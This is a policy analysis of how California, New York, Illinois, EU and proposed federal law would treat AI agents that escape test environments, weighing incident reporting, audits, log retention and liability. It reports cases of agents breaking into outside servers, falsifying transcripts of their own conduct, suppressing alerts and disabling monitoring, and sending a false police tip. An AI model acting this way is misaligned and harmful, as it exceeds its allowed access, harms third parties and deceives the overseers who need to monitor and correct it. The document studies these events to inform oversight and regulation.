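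Larch's intrusion is a cyberattack by a model that evaded control, but it is not a critical safety incident because nobody was hurt and the furniture maker's stolen designs are not worth $1 billion. The designs might qualify as a loss, since the statute counts intangible property, but a fall in the firm's share price would not. Even if the agent had copied its own weights to the furniture maker's server, Larch would not have to report that as a theft of weights unless somebody was injured.

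The gap is deliberate. A California State Assembly document on the bill's amendments lists a change that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting every odd event, but the state will not learn of most warning signs until somebody has been injured.

The duty to report urgent danger has the same weakness, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If Larch's agent had entered a hospital's network and could have switched off equipment at any moment, this duty would not apply before the first injury, unless the agent had also deceived Larch. A sensible company would call the hospital anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

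### Deception during a test

Deception is the only ground for reporting that does not require harm. Larch would have to report if its agent had hidden the intrusion from the company's monitors and the concealment showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

METR's *Frontier AI regulations* takes the exception for evaluations to cover tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, so a hacking test would not be exempt merely because it is a test. OpenAI designed its July run to measure whether agents could exploit software flaws, and nobody had asked them to falsify records of their own conduct. An agent can break into a dummy server without misleading the people watching it, so a developer would have a weak case if it argued that rewarding agents for defeating security also invites deception.

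The larger obstacle is showing a materially increased catastrophic risk. The falsification investigators found in OpenAI's transcripts was small in scale, and a developer could reasonably doubt that it indicated a risk of 50 deaths. OpenAI's October disclosure, that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, seems closer to what the legislature meant to cover. Whether it met the definition would depend on whether the agents had used deception and on how OpenAI itself judged the risk.

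### What California's officials and public would see

If the intrusion did qualify, Larch would have 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report would have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use. Because the period starts at discovery, the deadline doesn't apply if a developer fails to discover an incident because it didn't check its logs.

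The public would not see the report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined information. The office may pass reports to other officials, but the statute does not require either it or Larch to tell the furniture maker.

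Larch would also have to send the office a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This summary, which is also confidential, is probably the state's best chance of hearing about the case. But it would cover Larch's own assessment rather than list events, so Larch could leave out the intrusion if its assessors considered it too minor to bear on a catastrophe.

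SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents and manage the risks of internal use. Larch could promise in its framework to notify anyone whose computers its agents enter. The state could then penalise Larch for breaking that promise. A company's framework can therefore create a duty that the legislature left out, though competitors could avoid that duty by promising less.

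Failing to report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. A company that thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught would face an expected penalty of at most $100,000. Smaller developers of equally powerful models must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

California has no built-in way to correct the definition of "critical safety incident". The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that requirement does not cover "critical safety incident".

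### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, so Larch would not have to report the furniture maker's case in New York either.

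New York sets a stricter deadline for events that do qualify, giving a developer 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so managers cannot gain weeks by putting off a formal decision. The reports are exempt from disclosure, and the first anonymised annual report is due in 2028.

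The Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If Larch ran its test in California and the furniture maker's server was in Buffalo, the statute doesn't settle whether the model was operating partly in New York. A lawyer could argue that it was, because its commands ran in Buffalo. Larch would reply that the model never left Larch's computers.

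Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the main attack on Hugging Face. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the law's definition of an incident, which is again essentially California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and also allows 72 hours for reporting, but the report goes to the Attorney General as well as the state's emergency management agency. This improves enforcement because the official who can sue learns of the event directly. In California and New York, another office has to decide whether to pass the report on.

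Legislatures often use a bill passed elsewhere as a template, which can spread the bill's gaps. Three states now ask whether an incident involved internal use, but under the definition they share, none requires a developer to report the kind of incident that internal systems caused in 2026.

The FRONTIER bill, a federal proposal, goes further. Three of its four grounds for reporting require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control. Larch's agent left its test environment and attacked a stranger, which would very probably count as loss of control.

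### Whether European law covers a model in testing

The European Union's AI Act attaches most duties to "placing on the market" or "putting into service". It plainly covers selling a system, but Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, describes the coverage of internal use as an open question.

The main argument for coverage comes from Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". A company that gives its engineers a coding agent has arguably done that. Pistillo identifies other routes to coverage, since the Act also applies to deployers based in the Union and to companies elsewhere if the system's output is used there. If the furniture maker's server were in Lyon, Larch's agent would have sent its output to the Union, although Larch could say that nobody there used it.

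The definition of "putting into service" also requires that the system be used in the EU and for its intended purpose. On a plain reading, a test in California does not meet the first condition. A developer could also argue that testing what a system can do is different from using it for its intended purpose. This argument is persuasive for a model that only testers have run, but much less so for one that staff have relied on for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

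Two exclusions could also protect Larch. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service, which would probably include an ordinary hacking test of an unreleased model. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing for a system's intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Larch planned a simulation and lost control of it. The wording therefore suggests that a developer would escape the Act if its agent reached real computers by accident, though that would be an odd result.

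Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This might seem to cover OpenAI's persistent research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. Kwon and Casper think the exclusion is meant for systems such as those scientists build to study AI safety, and should not cover using AI to speed up commercial model development. Their reading is convincing because otherwise a developer could exempt its most powerful systems by calling every internal project research.

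The Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, separately from the systems built on them. Its provisions on models refer only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as a way to cover models used internally. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that is put into service. A working agent needs tools and connections, so most internal agents would qualify as such systems.

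But under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Larch would rely on that exception. A regulator could answer that safety testing is essential to selling a model, and that copying a firm's customer records affects its customers' rights. The second argument would be weaker if only furniture designs were involved. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create binding duties, so a court may have to decide.

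### The duty to report serious incidents

For models within its scope, European law does more for the furniture maker than the law of any of the three states. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

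The Act's definition of a serious incident would probably not cover the copied designs. It requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Taking personal data could breach fundamental rights law, but chair designs are not personal data.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the incidents that must be reported. Signatories must send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused. Kwon and Casper read the reporting duty as applying throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it.

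Larch could argue that the phrase refers only to breaches of its own security, such as the theft of its weights. That argument is poor, because the agent defeated Larch's security on its way to the furniture maker. Larch might succeed in arguing that a breach involving one small firm's designs is not serious.

Whether the Act covers Larch's unreleased agent could depend on which training run the agent came from. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, later versions that a provider develops from the same large training run are part of the same model's lifecycle. If the agent came from the same run as a model Larch already sold in Europe, Larch could hardly claim that it was outside the Act. Larch would have a much better case if the agent came from a new run that had produced nothing for sale.

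The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives, and there is no general duty to publish incident reports. European officials might therefore learn of Larch's intrusion in five days without the public learning of it.

| Law | Must Larch report the copied designs? | Who receives a report of a qualifying incident? | How fast? | Would the public see it? |
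|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, unless the agent also deceived Larch in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | No, with the same exception | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | No; anonymised information in an annual report from 2028 |
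| Illinois SB 315 | No, with the same exception | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No; anonymised information in an annual report from 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly, if the model is in scope, Larch signed the Code and the breach is serious | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days from awareness for a cybersecurity breach | No general publication |

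The three state laws shorten the reporting period to 24 hours when an event endangers life, but only if it already qualifies as an incident.

### What researchers found before the intrusions

Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025 that there appeared to be no rules for the internal use of advanced AI. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper surveyed the law in California, New York and Europe, along with one federal bill, and found that rules now existed but had three weaknesses.

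Both state laws require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which might refer to the number of users, the length of use or how far the company depends on the results. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But the ban that enforces this power applies to release, so a company that used its system only internally would face no effective sanction.

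The laws also rely on checks at fixed times, but internal systems change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company owes no new disclosure if it judged each change to be minor. The British institute made a similar mistake over internet access.

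They also find that regulators depend on the developer for information. New York will require large developers to register, so officials will know which companies to ask but not which internal systems those companies run. In Europe, officials get detailed reports on models that reach the market, but for models that don't, they get mainly a high-level description of procedures.

Kwon and Casper describe options for when a law could apply, without choosing between them. It could apply whenever a system does important work, reaches sensitive computers or runs with reduced safeguards. This matches the danger closely, but officials would have to trust the company's description. It could instead apply above a fixed amount of computing, which is easier to check but may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

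A simpler trigger for incident reports would avoid much of this difficulty. A rule could require a developer to report whenever one of its agents enters an outsider's computer without permission, whatever the agent was for and whether or not it caused injury. Engineers can usually recognise such an event without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The furniture maker's case would clearly qualify.

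Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious cases. This suggests that a duty to report break-ins would not overwhelm officials with trivial reports, though developers might raise that objection. The number of reports would rise if the duty covered every stray connection to a website, so the law would need to distinguish unauthorised entry from ordinary browsing.

A better objection is that early publicity could expose a flaw before the victim has repaired it. That justifies a delay in telling the public, but not the victim. Larch could notify the furniture maker and an authority within three days, and the authority could publish a short account under Larch's name once the furniture maker had secured its server.

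*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that after a developer reports an incident, a government agency should help amend the company's safety and security procedures. The proposal copies arrangements in other American industries where security is critical. The state laws give officials no such power, and without it they could do little with even a perfect report except file it or look for grounds to sue. However, the proposal's first step is a written safety case before deployment, which would come too late for most internal tests.

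### Protection for staff who speak up

If a company knows of an intrusion and stays silent, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

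Suppose one of Larch's safety engineers reports the furniture maker's case to the Attorney General. Larch didn't break SB 53 by keeping quiet, because the Act didn't require a report. To be protected, the engineer must therefore rely on the danger of a catastrophe, and Larch may argue that a few stolen designs don't reveal one. The Act's definition of an incident leaves out cases like this, which also weakens protection for the employees who might report them.

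California's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, is more useful here. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they reasonably believe violates a statute. An engineer can reasonably suspect that a break-in violated the state's hacking law, even if a prosecutor could not prove that anybody at Larch acted knowingly.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to victims or journalists. An engineer who phoned the furniture maker, or spoke to the press as Meta's unnamed insiders did, would be taking a serious risk. There are good reasons to keep trade secrets from newspapers, but leaving out victims is harder to justify. A legislature could protect an employee who tells an organisation only that a developer's agent entered its systems, and when.

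The law also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Sharing them with directors could matter as much as the protection from dismissal, because a written warning to directors is valuable evidence in a suit over poor oversight.

Illinois has adopted similar rules. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law does protect some disclosures of illegal or dangerous conduct. None of these protections helps if staff have not noticed the intrusion.

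### Auditors who visit and evaluators who stay

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must have an independent firm audit it every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

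The audit would give the public an outsider's findings about a named company, which no incident report in the three states will do. But the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and published reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The auditor would probably look at how Larch identifies incidents, because its framework must cover that, but it is not clear that the task includes searching Larch's test records for undisclosed break-ins.

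Checking test runs for incidents would also be a large task for an outside auditor. In July Anthropic searched 141,006 runs, six of which contained break-ins. An auditor who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the six. For a 90 per cent chance, the auditor would have had to read about 45,000. In practice auditors would need AI tools to search all the runs, and Anthropic's experience shows that such a search can miss a serious case.

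Annual audits are therefore better at finding bad procedures than at finding intrusions. An auditor could find that a developer never checks its test environments or has nobody with authority to stop a run. Fixing those problems might prevent a later break-in, but the furniture maker would not learn from the audit that it had already been broken into.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for months, with access to its systems while tests are running. One could have seen OpenAI's alert on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. The evaluator might have misjudged it, as the staff on call did, but would have had less reason to worry about interrupting an expensive run. The evaluator could also have asked the next morning whether anyone had found the cause.

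Outside investigations currently require the developer's permission. OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood's short visit. METR's longer investigation at Anthropic is a considerable improvement, but it still depends on the company's agreement.

A law could require developers to give an embedded evaluator access and forbid them to end it because of an unwelcome finding. It should also specify whom the evaluator must tell, because an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and reports only to management is in much the same position as an employee. If the evaluator had to notify an authority of any unauthorised entry, Larch could not keep the case to itself by deciding that it was not an incident. The evaluator should not come from the firm that built the test environment, since that firm would be judging its own mistakes.

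### Keeping the records

Nobody can investigate an intrusion months later unless the records survive. Anthropic found its four cases by searching records of past runs, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in the same way. If the companies had deleted these records after a month, several victims would probably never have known. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would make preserving logs a legal duty.

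Current state laws largely leave developers to decide whether to keep records of their tests. Companies must keep unredacted copies of published safety documents for five years, but that duty does not cover the logs of individual tests. A developer that deleted those logs to save storage, before anyone had threatened a lawsuit, might not break any rule. A company normally has to keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it cannot expect one over an intrusion that nobody has found.

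Agents can falsify transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did, so developers should also keep records that agents cannot alter, such as a separate log of every connection leaving the test environment. If Larch's transcript showed an uneventful run but its network log showed a large transfer from a furniture maker, the discrepancy would be a reason to investigate.

A sensible minimum for keeping logs would be the time victims have to sue. Under California's hacking law, this is three years from the act or from the discovery of the damage, whichever is later. Because discovery can come late, no fixed period would preserve the evidence for every claim, but three years would have covered all the known cases of 2026. Storage would cost money, and access would need tight control because the logs may contain other people's stolen data.

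Someone outside the company still has to obtain the preserved logs. The furniture maker doesn't know that Larch has anything to hand over, and a court will rarely let it search a company's files on suspicion alone. Even California's Attorney General, who knew what to ask for, is in dispute with OpenAI over what the company produced in response to his subpoena. Logs are most useful when the developer has a duty to search them and an inspector can check that it did.

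### Australia's planned reporting duty

Australia can base its definition on a real case. The Medicare break-in closely resembles the furniture maker's. In both, an internal agent took non-public data from someone else's system, and nobody was injured. If Australia adopted the American definition, OpenAI would not have to report the incident that led ministers to act.

The planned regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks. These checks may matter as much as the reporting, because the regulator would not have to take a company's word that it had nothing to report. The government has not yet publicly settled what counts as an incident or how soon a company must report one.

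A reporting deadline that started at discovery would have shortened only the weeks between OpenAI finding the Medicare break-in and reporting it. To get break-ins found sooner, the regulator would need to require regular searches of test records or live monitoring of agents that can reach the internet.

The Australian government would also have to decide who receives the report, because OpenAI's email was slow to reach the officials who needed it. A single address would cost little, even with staff who work weekends and must alert the affected organisation the same day.

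Enforcement is less certain, because the developers and their test records are mostly in the United States. Australia can fine companies that do business there, and OpenAI has reason to protect its Australian sales. But a developer with no product or staff in the country could ignore the regulator, even though its internal AI agents could reach Australian computers.

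## Whether liability makes testing safer or more secretive

Supporters of liability expect developers that must pay for their agents' intrusions to seal their test environments. Critics expect the same threat to make developers search fewer logs, write less down and tell outsiders less. Either response can save money, because developers pay only for harm that somebody traces to them.

### Dividing the harm by the chance of discovery

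Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, has a poorly sealed test environment that will cause $10 million of harm to strangers. Sealing it properly would cost $5 million, which is plainly worth spending. But people trace such harm to its source only one time in four, so Larch's expected liability is ¼ × $10 million = $2.5 million. Larch saves $2.5 million on average by leaving the environment as it is.

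A court can restore the incentive by multiplying damages by 1/p. Larch would then pay $40 million in the one case in four that reaches court, so its expected payment would again be $10 million and sealing the environment would be cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that deterrence ordinarily justifies such extra damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra $30 million makes up for the cases nobody discovers. This differs from the purpose of Gabriel Weil's punitive damages, which is to account for disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

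Polinsky and Shavell warn that shareholders and customers often bear a company's punitive damages, while the culpable employees receive no additional punishment. The case for multiplying damages against a developer therefore depends mainly on deterrence, and so on a reasonable estimate of p.

### When the developer controls the odds

A developer has far more control over p, the chance that an intrusion is traced to it, than a hit-and-run driver has over the number of witnesses, because the developer holds the logs. Suppose that outsiders working alone would trace 10 per cent of intrusions, and that a developer that searches its records and reports what it finds will certainly have to pay. If one developer in six does this, the share of all intrusions traced is ⅙ × 100% + ⅚ × 10% = 25%, the one in four that the court assumed.

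Multiplying every award by four now backfires. If Larch doesn't look, it has a 10 per cent chance of paying $40 million, an expected cost of $4 million. That is less than the $5 million for sealing the environment and far less than the $40 million it would pay after an honest search, so Larch will neither seal the environment nor search. Under ordinary damages, searching honestly would have cost Larch $9 million more than not looking, and the multiplier raises the difference to $36 million. The law professor Jennifer Arlen made a similar argument about corporate crime in 1994, showing that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them, since monitoring also produces evidence against the company.

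Supporters of liability can reply that a court may treat a failure to look for harm as careless in itself, but that helps only after someone has discovered the harm. A better answer is to make the payment depend on how the harm was discovered. The table compares four rules, in millions of dollars, and leaves out the cost of searching.

| Payment if outsiders expose the harm | Payment if Larch reports it | Expected cost of not looking | Cost of reporting | Larch's cheapest choice |
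|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | Leave the environment open and don't look |
| 40 | 40 | 4 | 40 | Leave the environment open and don't look |
| 100 | 8 | 10 | 8 | Seal the environment for 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Leave the environment open and report the harm |

### Lower payments for coming forward

The rule that charges $100 million for concealed harm and $8 million for reported harm follows the logic of *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). If a company pays slightly less for confessing than it expects to pay for staying silent, it will confess, and it still has nearly the same reason to prevent the harm. Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains: officials need not spend money catching those who report, and those who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

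Full immunity would ruin the scheme, because if Larch paid nothing for reported harm, it would have no financial reason to seal the environment. The $8 million rule also leaves victims $2 million short. A legislature could instead make companies compensate victims in full in every case and fine them for concealment. It might need the fine anyway, because the US Supreme Court normally limits punitive damages to about nine times compensation, and $90 million on top of $10 million in compensation already reaches that limit.

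A discount works less well on a developer that doesn't yet know whether it has anything to report. If Larch thinks there is a one in ten chance that its logs record an intrusion, the $2 million discount is worth only $200,000 to it on average, and it will not pay more than that for a search. Lower penalties can persuade a company to report what it already knows, but getting it to pay for an expensive search will usually require a duty to monitor.

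A safe harbour is a rule that promises lower penalties, or none, to anyone who meets set conditions. It needs to exclude recklessness, or the manager who read a warning about the open connection and ordered the test anyway could escape punishment by reporting the incident. But the companies with the worst conduct to reveal then have the least reason to come forward.

Legislators can reduce that problem by protecting the report but not the facts. American law does this for aircraft accidents. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims can still sue and prove the same facts from other sources. A similar rule for AI would let Larch write frankly about why its test failed, while the seed merchant could still demand Larch's logs.

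### What pilots report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead, and it removes names before sharing anything. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers by other means if the pilot reported the violation within ten days, did not commit it deliberately and had no other violation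 in the previous five years.

NASA has received around two million reports, so protection clearly gets people to report. How much it has improved safety is less clear. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved over that period. NASA also cautions that the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

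The comparison with pilots fits an AI developer's staff better than the developer itself. A pilot knows what she did wrong, could die from the next mistake and gains nothing by hiding the last one, while a developer may save money by leaving a test environment open. An engineer at Larch who notices an open connection before a test is in much the same position as the United crew. US agencies took a step toward collecting such cases on 16 October 2026, when they published voluntary practices for training and testing agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent overstepping its operator's controls. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says they also create channels for sharing near-misses with the government.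 Three agencies would receive these reports, including the National Security Agency, and none offers the protection from punishment that pilots get.

The FAA has a separate programme for airlines that waives fines for violations they disclose promptly and correct. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for days afterwards with the consent of a friendly FAA supervisor. Other inspectors told Congress, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million. Under a safe harbour, disclosure can thus become a way to get permission to continue a violation if nobody checks that the company has stopped.

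### When companies report themselves

American environmental law has the longest record of corporate self-reporting. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency has waived most of the fine when a company finds a violation itself, reports it quickly and fixes it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and the agency can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

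Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico reported in 2004 that the violations companies confessed under the policy were mostly minor, such as missing paperwork, compared with those that inspectors found. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that factories were more likely to confess if they faced enforcement or inspectors had recently visited them. Leniency therefore seems to work best on companies that already fear discovery.

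Competition law shows what happens when that fear is strong. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Since 2004 a company that confesses and helps the victims has owed them single damages instead of the usual triple damages. Each cartel member fears that another will confess first, but a developer that tests alone has no such rival, though an outside evaluator or an unhappy employee could report the harm first.

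The critics' best evidence comes from ordinary data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who handle breaches and reported that lawyers, worried about lawsuits, often tell investigators not to write a full report or put recommendations in writing. The company then loses some of the knowledge it needs to prevent another breach. AI developers hire from the same pool of lawyers, and a written account of why a system escaped during a test carries the same legal risk for them.

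### Disclosures that became evidence

OpenAI has published more about its failures than other developers have, and its opponents have used this material in their lawsuits. LASST, the non-profit that sued first, took much of its complaint from OpenAI's August technical report. According to the Associated Press, the state's complaint cites a research report from about November, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state says OpenAI also gave the Attorney General's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Hoefer observes that a candid report can help prevent the next incident and be just as valuable to a plaintiff. Google has said very little and faces no publicly known lawsuit over its agents' break-ins, so a lawyer who compared the two companies might well recommend silence.

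Yet OpenAI kept searching its records after LASST sued. By early October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing about 50 petabytes of records with its own models, and had notified more than 100 organisations, Information Age reports. One day of that search costs more than $400,000, the lower estimate of the penalty in California's suit. Fear of such a penalty cannot explain the search, although fear of a larger penalty or of the next accident might.

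Kwon also agreed that the break-in at the Medicare portal "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. OpenAI sent that email five weeks after 15 state attorneys general warned it that it may have broken the law, and 17 days after Alabama announced its subpoena. A company that cared only about minimising liability would not have sent it. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to give notice even with partial information. The company attributes the delay to checking the facts, but a lawyer's caution about admitting fault could also have caused it.

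In October, Anthropic further disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and that a model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Kahn writes that Anthropic seems to have found these cases only recently, by going back through its logs. It did so knowing that OpenAI's disclosures had ended up in a lawsuit. But Anthropic also filed for a stock market listing that month, and liability gives a company in that position a reason to disclose, because it may have to compensate investors if it hides a serious known risk from them.

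Other cases support the critics. Meta confirmed its break-in after a leak, and Google confirmed its own after Meta did. Developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. However, Meta and Google kept quiet before anyone had sued a developer over a test. They may have feared lawsuits, but the risk of embarrassment and lost customers would have been enough to keep them quiet.

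These cases refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that the threat of liability always stops a developer from searching and reporting. They cannot show whether it makes developers more or less open on average, because they involve four large companies over a few months, with no similar group that faced no liability. Leaks, public anger and pressure from the White House also affected these companies at the same time, and any developer that liability has silenced is missing from the sample.

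### California's subpoena

The dispute over California's subpoena is better evidence for the critics. Attorney General Rob Bonta served it around the end of September, saying that developers that fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could have had little doubt that the state would use its answers to try to hold it accountable. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the company still said it looked forward to providing information.

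California sued OpenAI about seven weeks later. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered mainly with material it had already published. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI admitted how many losses of control there were but has not answered detailed questions about them. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct what its models did.

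Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI has told the public a good deal about what its agents did, but has not published its staff's internal messages from before the restart. Critics of liability would predict roughly this pattern, because those messages matter most in proving fault. There is also an innocent explanation. Companies routinely negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, trade secrets and lawyers' advice, and seven weeks is a short time for a large investigation. No judge has found that OpenAI withheld anything it had to produce.

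Strict liability would leave less reason to withhold such messages, because a victim would not have to prove who knew what. But merely admitting that the agent belonged to OpenAI would become much more expensive, which could encourage a developer to hide the event itself.

California's suit may at least make silence less useful to companies. In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. Other companies will have a reason to answer more if OpenAI ends up worse off because it answered too little, but they will learn to publish less if the state wins mainly by quoting OpenAI's public reports.

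### The White House and the threat of lawsuits

The Trump administration has mostly sided with those who trust liability to make AI safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable", and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules, according to Stanciuc. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley's call at a Senate hearing for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

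This policy assumes that somebody would be liable. But Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The policy also assumes that victims find out. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents at once and repair any harm, warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to mandating anything from AI companies. But Congress had passed no law to back the demand, and a developer that ignored it would not have broken any reporting statute.

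The task force turned toward leniency when it met on 12 November, but published accounts differ on who would benefit. CNA reports that it discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says officials recommended limiting liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

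Hugging Face could reasonably expect leniency for being hacked by an agent that used a previously unknown flaw. A safe harbour for OpenAI, however, would protect the company that caused the harm. It would be defensible only if it required prompt notice to the victim and full compensation, and excluded recklessness. None of the three accounts mentions such conditions.

The Justice Department took a more promising approach on 3 December, when it announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI. The guidance emphasises limits on what a system may do without approval, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). If prosecutors give real credit for monitoring, a developer has a reason to look for problems even though it may find some. But the guidance concerns prosecutions and does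 not reduce what a developer owes in a civil suit.

### Four conditions for choosing rules over lawsuits

Liability applies after harm has happened, while regulation applies beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

One argument for liability is that it lets developers, who know far more about their models than officials do, choose their own precautions. But the precautions missing in 2026 were fairly simple, such as checking for open connections, watching the logs and testing a repair before restarting. An inspector could require these without knowing how the developer trained the model.

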